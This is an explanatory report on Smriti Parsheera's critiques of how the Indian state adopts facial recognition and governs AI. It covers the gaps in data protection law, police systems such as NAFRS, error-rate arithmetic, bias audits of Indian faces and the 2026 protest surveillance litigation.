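# Smriti Parsheera's critiques of the Indian state's approach to AI governance

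## Who is Smriti Parsheera, and what has the Indian government done about AI?

Smriti Parsheera is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who studies how the state and companies use digital technology. She mainly argues that the Indian state adopts intrusive systems before it has a law to authorise them, evidence that they work, or safeguards for the people they affect. She has argued this in most detail about facial recognition, software that verifies or identifies people from their faces. In *Facial recognition technologies in India*, Parsheera (2020) objected to the technology's rapid spread "without any accompanying checks and balances", and above all to its use by the police.

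She studied law at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and took a master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania. According to her profile from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, she worked on mergers and acquisitions at a Delhi law firm before moving into public policy. She then worked for the UN Development Programme, India's competition regulator, and the research staff of the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, which was tasked with redrafting India's financial laws. At the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute in New Delhi, she helped start a programme on technology policy and later led it, according to her biography from SFLC.in, a digital rights group. She went on to a fellowship with the CyberBRICS Project, which is hosted by FGV Law School in Brazil and compares digital policy across the BRICS countries,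 and to doctoral research at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi.

Her most recent profile, the Interledger Foundation's *Smriti Parsheera*, lists her as an independent researcher who is completing that doctorate. In 2024–25 she was an ambassador for the foundation, which promotes open payment systems. According to the foundation, her project was a study of digital and financial inclusion in Lahaul-Spiti, the remote Himalayan district she comes from.

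Parsheera has spent much of her career close to rule-making, and it shows in what she asks for. In her 2020 article, she raises familiar worries about privacy, but she also objects, as a regulator might, that nobody had consulted the public on any of the uses of facial recognition she discussed or systematically weighed the costs against the benefits.

Her main texts on these questions are:

- 2019: *Adoption and regulation of facial recognition technologies in India: Why and why not?*, a paper for the Data Governance Network and the long version of her argument.
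- 2019: *Responsible AI: A Global Policy Framework*, a book that CyberBRICS's *Smriti Parsheera* credits to her and several co-authors.
- January 2020: *Facial recognition technologies in India: Why we should be concerned*, the shorter article that she drew from the 2019 paper.
- 2021: *1.4 billion missing pieces?*, a workshop paper with G. Jain that audits how accurately facial processing tools handle Indian faces. Later researchers cite it in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022).
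- 2023: *Private and Controversial*, a book she edited on public health and privacy in India.
- 2024: *Stack is the New Black?*, on India Stack, the set of government-backed digital systems for identity, payments and data sharing. She finds three faults in it: coercion to adopt, little public participation in decisions, and weak accountability.

None of these is mainly about the government's AI strategy or its AI guidelines. Her argument is relevant to those documents, but any conclusion about them drawn from it is an application of her view rather than something she has said.

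### The institutions and their papers

NITI Aayog and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) have written most of India's national AI policy. NITI Aayog (NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India) is the central government's policy think tank. The cabinet created it by resolution in 2015. It has no Act of Parliament behind it and cannot make rules, issue licences or impose fines. MeitY became a ministry in July 2016 (Forum of Federations, *Government with Algorithms*, 2025). It can make binding rules, but only where an Act gives it the power.

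NITI Aayog's and MeitY's work on AI overlapped from the beginning. The finance minister used the 2018–19 budget speech to ask NITI Aayog to establish a national AI programme, and SPRF's *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025) traces the national strategy to that mandate. MeitY formed its own AI committees the same month. Late in 2019, the ThePrint column *Indian case studies talk about AI application* reported that the two were still arguing over who should lead. It also noted that the 2018 strategy documents were specific about where to apply AI but general about ethics.

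None of these documents is legally binding. In India, a legal duty comes from the Constitution, an Act, rules that a minister makes under an Act, or a court. A strategy states what the government would like to happen. In the cover note to its draft *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), NITI Aayog warned that the text was for discussion only and might not reflect the think tank's views. The finished papers were no longer drafts, but they still had no legal force.

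Ministry guidelines are also non-binding. In December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that its AI guidelines were "principle-based and not prescriptive" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). *Towards AI sovereignty* (Vipra, 2025) classes the advisory on AI models that MeitY sent to online platforms in March 2024 as non-binding. The advisory first told platforms to get the government's permission before releasing under-tested models, but after industry protests MeitY dropped that demand within about two weeks. The rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media that took effect on 20 February 2026 do bind the online intermediaries they cover, because MeitY made them under the Information Technology Act. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls them the country's first binding obligations specific to AI.

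Non-binding documents can still matter, because a department may copy a principle into a contract and a judge may treat a guideline as evidence of good practice. But someone the police have misidentified using a camera cannot sue them for ignoring a NITI Aayog principle and would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution.

The main steps so far:

- February 2018: MeitY sets up four committees on AI, one of them on safety, law and ethics.
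- June 2018: NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* appears.
- February 2021: NITI Aayog (2021) publishes Part 1 of its Responsible AI paper, on principles.
- August 2021: NITI Aayog adds Part 2, on how to put the principles into practice.
- November 2022: NITI Aayog circulates a draft paper on facial recognition, its first test case for the principles; the version on its website is NITI Aayog (2024).
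- March 2024: the cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to fund computing power, data, models and applications, with Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees).
- January 2025: MeitY publishes a report on developing AI governance guidelines, the basis of the later text according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025).
- 5 November 2025: MeitY releases the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Press Information Bureau (2025) announces as a "key milestone".
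- 11 June 2026: the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says that India needs a new law for AI, a shift that Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, sets against the government's earlier position.
- 8 October 2026: Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, as reported in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).
- 6 December 2026: the paper is late, and MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

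Funding was the firmest commitment on that list before 2026. According to the Press Information Bureau, by February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had brought more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, into a subsidised national facility. No measure of comparable force yet specifically restricts how government departments use AI, though general law such as the Constitution still applies.

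In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a single AI law across all sectors at that stage, but six months later its minister wanted an AI-specific one. The reasons officials have given mostly concern harms caused by private actors. Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that the ministry's top civil servant cited disinformation and cyber threats. Vaishnaw spoke in October of deepfakes and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks. Parsheera's main worry is the state's own use of AI. A law could cover both, but nobody outside government can tell whether this one will until the consultation paper appears.

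### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software first finds a face in a photograph or video frame. It then converts the face into a set of numbers, often called a template. SFLC.in's *Deployment of Facial Recognition Technology for State Surveillance and Monitoring* calls it a "facial data map". The software compares this template with one or more stored templates and scores each pair for similarity. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when a score passes it. A match means the images are similar enough to pass that threshold, but it does not establish who the person is.

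In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the software checks their face against the single template on file for that identity. Unlocking a phone works this way. So does the face authentication that the issuing authority for Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, announced in January 2018. In one-to-many identification, the software searches a gallery of stored faces for a match to an unknown one, as when police run a still from a street camera against a database of photographs. NAFRS, the national police system that the National Crime Records Bureau proposed in 2019, includes one-to-many searches.

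Parsheera sorts the uses into four groups by purpose. The first, identity verification, covers welfare payments, bank checks and school attendance. The second, access control, builds on verification and covers phones, cash machines and airport gates, including Digi Yatra, the civil aviation ministry's scheme for boarding flights by face. The third, security and surveillance, troubles her most. The fourth, commercial use, includes some applications that identify people, such as tagging friends in photographs, and others that don't need to, such as advertising screens that guess a passer-by's age and gender.

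The software can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or miss a true match (a false negative). A stricter matching threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Which error matters more depends on the use. A false negative in a welfare system can turn away someone entitled to food or money, while a false positive in policing can bring an innocent person under investigation.

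The size of the gallery matters too, and this is the main technical reason to keep verification and identification apart. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Call that rate $f$. In a one-to-one check an impostor has a one in 100,000 chance of getting through. Now search for a person who is not in the gallery at all, among $N$ stored faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

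$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With 100,000 faces in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is about 63 per cent. With a million faces, the search returns ten wrong people on average. Real comparisons are not fully independent, and operators of large systems compensate by using stricter thresholds, which cause more missed matches. Still, an error rate that seems negligible at an airport gate can be serious in a police search, and a vendor's single accuracy figure means little without the task and the gallery size.

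### The Puttaswamy test

In August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The state may intrude on that right only if it meets conditions the court set in the judgment. In 2018, in a second judgment under the same name, on Aadhaar, the court divided one of those conditions, proportionality, into finer steps. The combined conditions are listed below, with invented examples.

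1. Legality: a law must authorise the intrusion. A police force that scans crowds on the strength of a purchase order alone fails at this point.
2. Legitimate aim: the state must pursue a proper public purpose. Finding missing children qualifies, and keeping track of a minister's critics does not.
3. Suitability: the measure must have a rational connection to the aim. Cameras that cannot recognise faces after dark do little to catch burglars who work at night.
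4. Necessity: no less intrusive measure may serve the aim equally well. If a paper register records teachers' attendance just as reliably, a school department cannot justify scanning their faces.
5. Balance: the harm to people's rights must not outweigh the gain. Scanning everyone at a large, peaceful rally to find one pickpocket would probably fail.
6. Procedural guarantees: there must be protection against abuse. An independent official might have to approve each search, and a person whom the software wrongly matched might have a right to complain.

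The third, fourth and fifth conditions together make up proportionality. The sixth has slightly weaker authority because it came from one judge, Sanjay Kishan Kaul, in a separate opinion in 2017, though lawyers commonly list it with the others.

Under the first condition, a department cannot cite the government's AI strategies or guidelines as its authority for an intrusion, however sensible their contents, because they are not laws. The remaining conditions are matters of judgment and depend on facts about a particular system that the department running it usually holds. In 2020, Parsheera was confident that sweeping police use of facial recognition would fail the court's tests, but she worried about who would have to prove it. She argued that under the data protection bill then before Parliament, citizens would have to do so in court, one challenge at a time.

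## Why does she want a law in place before the government uses facial recognition?

In a January 2020 article, Parsheera wrote that any use of facial recognition, by the state or a company, has to be "preceded by the adoption of a robust data protection law". India had no such law at the time. The article draws on her longer 2019 paper, which covers the technology's growing use in India and the problems of secrecy, lost privacy, unreliable results and bias.

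She wants the law first partly because a system tends to acquire new uses once it is built. Limits can also come late, as they did with Aadhaar. The authority that runs Aadhaar announced face authentication in 2018, then ordered telecom companies to start checking their subscribers' faces. The government lost the power to impose such checks on private companies only after the Supreme Court's Aadhaar judgment that September, when the orders had already gone out. Parsheera noted that the government could still use face checks to distribute welfare.

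### Why the police worry her most

Parsheera objects to something in each of the four functions of facial recognition she describes, from identity checks to advertising. Government use concerns her more because of the imbalance of power between citizen and state and the likely consequences when the state abuses that power. Her article mentions Chaayos, a chain of tea cafés that used customers' faces to take payments and record reward points. If a café mistakes one customer for another, it bills the wrong person, but the same mistake by the police can lead to an arrest.

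She also fears that people will stay away from meetings and marches if they expect the police to identify them there. Her example is Hong Kong, where masked protesters pulled down lamp posts fitted with surveillance equipment and the government responded with measures against masks, which also affected people who cover their faces for religious, cultural or practical reasons. She did not think democracies were exempt, and cited a 2019 index from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which 64 of the 75 countries studied were using facial recognition for surveillance. These examples make her fear reasonable, but her article has no evidence on how many people in India have stayed at home because of cameras.

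### The national police system

The National Crime Records Bureau, which keeps crime data for the home ministry, issued its tender for NAFRS in June 2019. Under the plan, an officer would photograph someone in the field and send the picture to the local police station, which would search for a match through a central web application open to every station in the country, according to Biometric Update's *India issues RFP for national biometric facial recognition system*. The stated purpose was to identify criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies.

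Parsheera concentrated on where the stored faces would come from. The tender listed the national network of police records, the passport authorities, the Central Finger Print Bureau, the government's portal for missing children and "any other image database available with police / other entity". She took this to mean that virtually every database in the country could be linked to the system. A person who had only applied for a passport or enrolled at a university could then appear in a police search, and the police would not need a new law to add the records.

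The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, sent the bureau a legal notice about the project. The bureau replied that the project was narrower than the tender implied. Parsheera accepted that it might be "slightly narrower", but thought a system of that design and scale was clearly likely to undergo "mission creep", where a tool gradually spreads beyond the purpose that justified it.

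The bureau and the ministry did make some real concessions. In March 2020 the home ministry told the Rajya Sabha that the system would use only police records and that only police officers would have access to it (Biometric Update, *India authorizes roll out of automated biometric facial recognition in police investigations*). Two months later the bureau had taken its 172-page tender offline for revision, though Biometric Update's *National biometric facial recognition system tender delayed for eighth time* still listed passport photographs among the sources. The revised tender ruled out a connection to street cameras, which had been part of the original plan (Biometric Update, *Bids for India's national biometric facial recognition system pushed back*). But these concessions were promises and procurement terms, which a later minister or tender could undo without going to Parliament.

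In March 2020, the same month as the ministry's assurance, Home Minister Amit Shah told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that investigators of that year's Delhi riots had fed voter identity and driving licence data into facial recognition software. His statement shows that Parsheera's worry about non-police databases was realistic, although it doesn't show that the bureau broke its word, because the software was not NAFRS.

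NAFRS itself moved slowly, and by August 2020 the bureau had postponed the bid deadline ten times. Save Our Privacy's *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*, a reply to NITI Aayog's 2022 draft on facial recognition, described the national system as still in development. It also counted at least 29 facial recognition projects run by state and city police. It is unclear whether NAFRS is now in operation. The delay has mattered less than it might have because local forces went ahead with their own systems.

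### The gap in the law

When Parsheera wrote, the rules under the Information Technology Act, 2000 already classed biometric data as sensitive, but they bound only a "body corporate", roughly a company or firm. A police department that stored the faces of a whole city therefore had few duties under them. SFLC.in's *Analysis of the Facial Recognition Technology-enabled Surveillance Landscape in India* also criticises this limit.

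The PDP Bill of 2019 would have closed part of that gap. It classed both the state and companies as "data fiduciaries" and required them to get a person's explicit consent before processing biometric data, unless another ground applied, such as a law or a court order. Large users of biometric data would have had to assess the risks in advance. The government could also have banned some uses of it, though Parsheera pointed out that the bill gave no guidance on when it should do so or against whom.

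The bill then exempted much of policing. An earlier draft, which a committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna submitted in July 2018, had also made allowances for law enforcement, but with conditions attached. Parsheera identified three that the 2019 bill removed:

- The police had to process personal data in a fair and reasonable way.
- The processing had to be "necessary and proportionate" to its purpose.
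- Victims and witnesses ordinarily kept the law's usual protections, such as consent and limits on reuse, unless this might harm the case.

The second condition matters most for facial recognition. If someone stole a phone at a railway station, the 2018 draft would have required the police to justify scanning every passenger for a week instead of checking ten minutes of footage from one platform. The 2019 bill would not have required this, because its exemption covered the prevention or investigation of any offence, however minor. The bill also let the government exempt entire agencies on grounds such as public order and the security of the state. Parsheera concluded that the bill would strengthen the state's use of facial recognition rather than check it.

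### A banned protest

Her main example shows how the exemption could combine with older police powers. It starts with Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which let officials forbid gatherings in a particular area.

1. Officials issue a Section 144 order.
2. People hold a peaceful protest in the area anyway, and so break the order.
3. The exemption covers any "contravention of any law", so the police can use facial recognition on the crowd without meeting the bill's usual requirements.
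4. Section 91 of the same code lets the police demand any "document or other thing" for an investigation. They use it to collect student identity cards, driving licences and passport records.
5. The software compares the faces in the crowd with those records.

Parsheera thought the bill could give the authorities "a free pass" to scan protesters on a mass scale.

Parsheera accepted that exempting the police from data protection duties would not authorise them to scan anyone, and that the Puttaswamy test would still apply. But the bill would still have changed who had to act. A statutory duty of proportionality would require the police to justify each use. Without one, the scanning could go ahead until somebody persuaded a court that it was unconstitutional.

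In principle, once a petitioner has established an intrusion on privacy, the state has to justify it. But the petitioner still has to find out that the scanning happened, pay for a lawyer and wait, while the police hold most of the evidence. S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, faced these difficulties after police stopped him during a pandemic lockdown, told him to take off his mask and photographed him without giving a reason. He sent the city's police chief a legal notice and got no answer. In December 2021 he sued over Telangana state's use of facial recognition, in what The Star's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022) called the first such case in India.

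### The missing children

Parsheera's own article contains the best evidence against waiting for a law. In April 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the Delhi Police to use facial recognition to trace missing children. The police compared photographs of missing children with a database of more than 45,000 children in children's homes, and reportedly identified close to 3,000. If the court had waited for Parliament to pass a data protection law, many of those children might have stayed missing for years.

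Parsheera called the identification of missing children in care homes "certainly a positive outcome". But she asked what had happened to the data of the more than 40,000 other children who matched no missing child, whether the police would keep it, and whether they could use it later in criminal investigations. A child in a care home is in no position to refuse such a search and may not know it took place.

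The case weakens a strict version of her position, that nobody should use the technology until a general law is in force. It weakens her broader argument less. The police used the technology on a court's order, for one purpose, against a defined set of photographs, rather than to scan a crowd. Her questions are about storage and reuse, and a few lines of legislation could have settled them without stopping the search.

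### The law that India passed

The government withdrew the PDP Bill in August 2022, and a year later Parliament passed the DPDP Act. Section 17 of the Act exempts processing for the "prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of any offence or contravention of any law". For such work the police do not have to give notice, get consent or let people see and correct their data, though they must still take reasonable steps to keep it secure. The section does not require the processing to be necessary or proportionate. It also lets the central government exempt any state body from the entire Act on grounds that include public order.

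Parsheera's 2020 objections were to the earlier bill, but they apply to this wording almost unchanged. In one respect, the Act protects faces less than the bill would have, because it has no separate category of sensitive data and so gives a face template the same basic protection as an email address. Seven months after the Act passed, Sinha's *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (2024) still described a "relative regulatory vacuum".

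Most of the Act is not yet in operation either. The government issued the rules in November 2025 and scheduled the Act to take effect in stages. The provisions creating the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent, were to follow after a year. The main duties and rights, the Section 17 exemptions and the repeal of the old provision on companies were to take effect after eighteen months, in May 2027. The rules set standards for the state when it handles personal data to provide benefits, subsidies or licences, but those standards do not cover policing. On this timetable, the position in December 2026 is much the same as Parsheera found it in January 2020. Companies have some duties over the facial data they store, but the police have almost none under data protection law.

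### The 2026 protests

In the summer of 2026, something close to her example happened at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site. Students and a group called the Cockroach Janta Party held a long sit-in there after question papers leaked from NEET, the national medical entrance exam. A.A. Rahim, a member of the Rajya Sabha from Kerala, petitioned the Supreme Court over the police surveillance. Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, alleges that officers ran facial recognition from a surveillance vehicle and through smart glasses without putting up a notice. He also says the police had permitted the sit-in. If he is right, they used facial recognition without first banning assembly, which is where Parsheera's example begins.

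The petition is also relevant to mission creep. It cites a 2022 reply to a Right to Information Act request, in which the Delhi Police said their use of facial recognition was generally restricted to missing persons, dead bodies and "heinous cases". Four years later they had units at the entrances to a student protest. Even if the police were still looking for serious offenders there, they were now using a tool that had helped to find lost children to check people on their way into a demonstration.

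The police do not deny using facial recognition. In August they told the court that it flagged only people with criminal records and did not build profiles of everyone present, as Roy reported in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said it had identified 2,873 such people between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, added that officers checked a match in the field before acting on it, according to Live Law's *Pleas against police action during CJP student protests* (2026). The police also had a serious reason to want help. Mehta told the court that violence at the protests had injured more than 280 officers, while the petitioners accused the police of using pellet guns and nail-studded batons on students.

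This defence has two problems. The software can identify people with records only by comparing each face with the stored ones, so it has to process the faces of peaceful protesters too, even if it deletes them a moment later. The "criminal records" also include people whom the police have accused of serious offences but no court has convicted.

Parsheera anticipated a similar dispute over legal authority. The police say that they hold the stored biometrics lawfully. Rahim replies that the main statute, the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022, lets them take measurements from people such as convicts and those under arrest, but has no provision for bystanders at a lawful assembly. Both can be right, since holding biometrics lawfully does not by itself authorise the police to scan a crowd against them. Rahim's remedy is more specific than the general data protection law Parsheera asked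 for in 2020. He wants the court to stop biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law that expressly authorises and regulates it, as The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reported.

The Supreme Court of India has so far given protesters only temporary protection. In its interim order of 28 July in *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), it told the authorities to preserve the footage and keep protesters' data out of the public domain, but it did not restrict facial recognition. In August it appointed a committee under a retired judge, R. Subhash Reddy. According to The Leaflet's *Supreme Court Constitutes High-Powered Committee to Probe Police Action Against Jantar Mantar*, the committee's tasks include examining the surveillance of protesters and the routine use of blanket bans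 on assembly under Section 163 of the new criminal procedure code (formerly Section 144). The judges kept the constitutional questions about facial recognition for themselves, as The Hitavada reported in *SC to set up panel to probe NEET protest police excesses*.

The outcome may depend on whether people have any privacy in public places. If they have none, the police need no special law to scan them, and this part of Parsheera's argument fails. The central government made roughly that argument about the filming of the protest. It told the Delhi High Court in July that "every protest is videographed" and that a claim to privacy in a public space was "ironical", according to Thapliyal (2026), in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*. However, the lead opinion in the 2017 Puttaswamy judgment held that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in public. Filming is also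 less intrusive than facial recognition, which can identify a stranger in the footage within seconds.

On 3 November 2026 the Supreme Court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites, asking the other side to respond. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what expectation of privacy is reasonable in a public place, as Jain (2026) reported in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*. By early December the court had not ruled.

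## Why does she think accuracy and data protection law are not enough?

Parsheera expects the technology to keep improving, and her argument does not depend on its mistakes. In her 2020 article, she called good technical performance "only a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for using it. She wants further safeguards because even error-free software could identify every student at a sit-in, and because a data protection law could still leave the public ignorant of how often the software fails and why the police needed it.

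She is also wary of accuracy figures, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the system is used for. She credits the researcher Vidushi Marda with the contrast between a false negative that denies someone welfare and a false positive that brings "unwarranted investigation, embarrassment and harassment" from the police.

### Small error rates at Indian scale

Suppose 10 million people collect food rations each month by showing their faces to a camera, and the software fails to recognise 1 per cent of them. The vendor can truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, but 100,000 people a month go home without food unless somebody at the shop can override the software.

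Now take a police database, again with invented numbers:

- The gallery holds 5 million faces.
- The software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons.
- The police run 1,000 searches a year, and in 300 of them the person they want is in the gallery.
- The software finds that person nine times out of ten, which gives 270 correct matches.

The expected number of false matches is

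$$1{,}000 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5{,}000$$

About 95 per cent of the matches therefore point to the wrong person, despite the seemingly tiny error rate. If the vendor cuts the error rate to a tenth, the false matches fall to 500, which is still almost two for every correct one. If the police then expand the gallery to 50 million faces because the software has improved, the false matches rise to 5,000 again. Parsheera's objection to NAFRS drawing on "any other image database" is thus technical as well as legal, since each added database also adds false matches.

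### The London trial

Police forces usually reply that an officer checks each match before acting on it. Parsheera's article cites a trial that tested this, in which the London police used live facial recognition to scan passers-by against a watchlist. She wrote that only 8 of the 46 matches proved correct, a success rate of about 19 per cent, but 8 out of 46 is about 17 per cent. Fussey and Murray (2019) explain the difference in the original report, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They left out three alerts that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat match, and 8 out of the remaining 42 is 19 per cent.

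Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible and tried to stop people over the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identities of 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly matched. Some of the dismissed alerts may have been correct, so the share of correct alerts could be higher than 19 per cent. The 14 wrong matches are more troubling, because an officer had looked at each one and believed it. The government's lawyer cited checks in the field in defence of the Delhi Police, but while these may prevent a wrongful arrest, they happen only after the police have stopped an innocent person.

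The trial was small and used software from 2018 and 2019, so it cannot predict the error rate in Delhi. Another of its findings is still relevant. The software correctly matched some people who were on the watchlist for serious offences that the justice system had already dealt with, and the police arrested them for lesser ones. Better matching would not have helped them, because the fault was in the records. Fussey and Murray also criticised the police for focusing on technical performance without a clear plan for assessing whether the technology was useful to policing.

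### The audit of Indian faces

Most of the research on bias that Parsheera cited in 2020 came from the United States. The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested whether commercial software could identify the gender of African and European parliamentarians. The software misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The sample included no Indians. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (2021), Jain and Parsheera ran a similar test on Indian faces, which they believed was the first of its kind.

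They used photographs that election candidates had filed with the Election Commission of India between May 2019 and November 2020. Removing duplicates and faulty entries left 32,184 people from every state and union territory. They ran the photographs through four commercial tools: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition, the Chinese Face++ and the Indian FaceX. Each tool had to find the face, classify the person's gender and estimate their age, and they compared the results with what the candidates had declared.

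- **Finding the face.** Amazon's tool failed on 0.05 per cent of the photographs and Microsoft's on 3.17 per cent, or just over a thousand people. FaceX failed on 865.
- **Gender.** All four tools did worse on women. Face++ classified 14.68 per cent of women as men but made almost no mistakes about men. FaceX got almost 11 per cent of women wrong and 1.35 per cent of men, according to Scroll.in's *Facial recognition technology isn't wholly accurate at reading Indian faces, find researchers*. None of the tools could correctly classify the 14 candidates who had registered as third gender, because the software only offered two answers.
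- **Age.** Even with a margin of ten years either way, the tools got between 14.3 and 42.2 per cent of ages wrong. They tended to guess too young, especially for older people.

The result for Face++ matters most for policy. In an earlier audit by other researchers, which reused the Gender Shades photographs, its tool had misclassified only 2.5 per cent of women. A government that relied on that audit would have expected far fewer errors than Indian women faced. Given FaceX's results, buying from an Indian company would not have been a safeguard either.

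Jain and Parsheera acknowledge an important limit of their audit, which is that it did not test facial recognition. The 14.68 per cent figure is the share of women whose gender Face++ got wrong, not a rate of false matches. Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still match two photographs of her correctly. Results for one task or tool also cannot be applied to another. In face detection, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) found slightly more errors for masculine-presenting people in most of its datasets. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that only 169 of the 440 photographs of African-American men that Microsoft's tool misclassified were also misclassified by both of the other tools tested.

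The sample was also limited. Only 10.95 per cent of the candidates were women, and the data did not allow a comparison by caste or tribe. Most of the photographs were evenly lit portraits taken from the front, so the tools would probably do worse on street camera footage. Microsoft and Amazon had also stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to the police by then. The audit is good evidence that accuracy figures from abroad may not hold in India, but it cannot show how often an Indian police system identifies the wrong person.

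### Evidence from 2026

The audit describes software more than five years old, but more recent figures from Britain suggest that large gaps between groups remain. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, covers a London police pilot that puts facial recognition on officers' phones. It reports that the research behind the pilot found a false positive rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women, the highest it cites, and that Black and Asian people may face error rates far above those for white men. In Britain "Asian" mostly means people of South Asian descent, which makes the finding relevant to India. The rates depend on the matching threshold, so they don't carry over directly to a force that uses a different one.

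A low average error rate can hide such gaps. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) makes this point about a police trial in Western Australia that scanned 905,117 faces with a very low overall error rate. It cites tests by NIST, the US standards institute, in which false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

On 13 September 2026, police in Ludhiana, Punjab, shot dead two men they described as gangsters, and the city's police commissioner named one of them as Sandeep Singh of Amritsar, according to IANS's *Two gangsters shot dead in Punjab; shooting bid averted* (2026). But Sandeep was alive and out on bail. The dead man was Gurpreet Singh, an 18-year-old whose photograph the state's facial recognition system had matched to the wrong record, according to CaraComp's *Police Facial Recognition System Named a Living Man Dead* (2026). There is no sign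 that the match led to the shooting, but the commissioner apparently named the wrong man because officers treated the match as proof of identity.

### Would better data solve the problem?

A fair objection, supported by good evidence, is that these are faults in particular products and that companies can fix them. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, used fairly simple training methods to cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent in one setting. Some gaps may also come from the test rather than the software. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that the lower accuracy for women largely disappeared once they balanced the test photographs for how hairstyles cover the face.

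Parsheera accepts that research of this kind leads to useful fixes but doubts that they reach everyone. She told Scroll.in that companies had improved their tools for the group that Gender Shades studied, "but it's not an improvement universally", which leaves civil society to find each new problem. Fairness datasets are also still catching up. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which presents a new set of Indian faces for testing models that handle both images and text, criticises existing datasets for treating "Indian" as a single category.

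More fundamentally, she argues that some of the harm would remain, and could even grow, if the software were perfect. In her 2019 paper she asked whether more accurate algorithms might become an "even more potent tool for targeted mis-treatment and discrimination". One reason for concern is whose faces are in the gallery. Divij Joshi, a technology lawyer, told Scroll.in that tribal and lower-caste people make up a disproportionate share of those in Indian police systems. Perfect software would recognise them every time they passed a camera, but would not identify someone who had committed the same offence and had no police record.

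So better data at least partly addresses the complaint about wrong matches, but not the one about surveillance. It strengthens the case for uses where error is the main worry, such as checking a traveller's face against their own passport.

Her claim that accuracy is necessary also needs some qualification. Jain and Parsheera note that government agencies told the Delhi High Court facial recognition had been as little as 2 per cent accurate in finding missing persons, and that the software often matched missing boys to pictures of girls. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the software missed most of the people or mostly suggested the wrong ones. Yet the search of Delhi's children's homes did trace missing children. Poor software can be worth using if staff can check each suggestion carefully and a wrong one does little harm. Her own contrast between welfare and policing supports this,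 because it ties the accuracy a system needs to the damage its errors do.

### What data protection law leaves out

A data protection law mainly regulates those who use personal data. A company that sells matching software to the police may never handle facial images itself, so the law does little to regulate it. Parsheera argued that even a good version of the PDP Bill would not make developers and vendors disclose their models, their training data or their rates of false positives and false negatives. She also wanted people to know where the gallery images came from and why the authorities chose a particular vendor.

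She used a drug case to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. A Florida court had convicted someone of selling drugs after an algorithm put that person first on a list of probable matches, with "one star of confidence". The defendant never saw the rest of the list, which might have included the real seller.

Disclosure would also make independent audits possible. Jain and Parsheera could test their four tools because the companies sold access to them, but outsiders have no such access to a police system. Even with that access, Jain told Scroll.in, he could not tell whether the bias came from the model or from the data behind it. Vendors may have a fair claim to keep their code secret, but that claim is much weaker for error rates by gender or region, which a police force could demand in its tender. According to Joshi, officials have often not asked the right questions, and those buying the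 tools tend to know little about how they work. A paper from the Vidhi think tank also found opaque processes and private incentives where companies supply the police, as Biometric Update reported in *What is the private sector's role in facial recognition use*.

An audit can measure how well a system works, but a department still has to decide whether to use it at all. Parsheera therefore asked for a "robust framework" for judging whether each use of facial recognition is suitable and proportionate, and what risks it brings. She had made that judgement for NAFRS in her 2019 paper and concluded that the tender failed the Puttaswamy test, because the system had no basis in statute and would operate without people's knowledge or consent. Her 2020 article does not say who should run the framework or how accurate a system must be, both of which a regulator would need to know.

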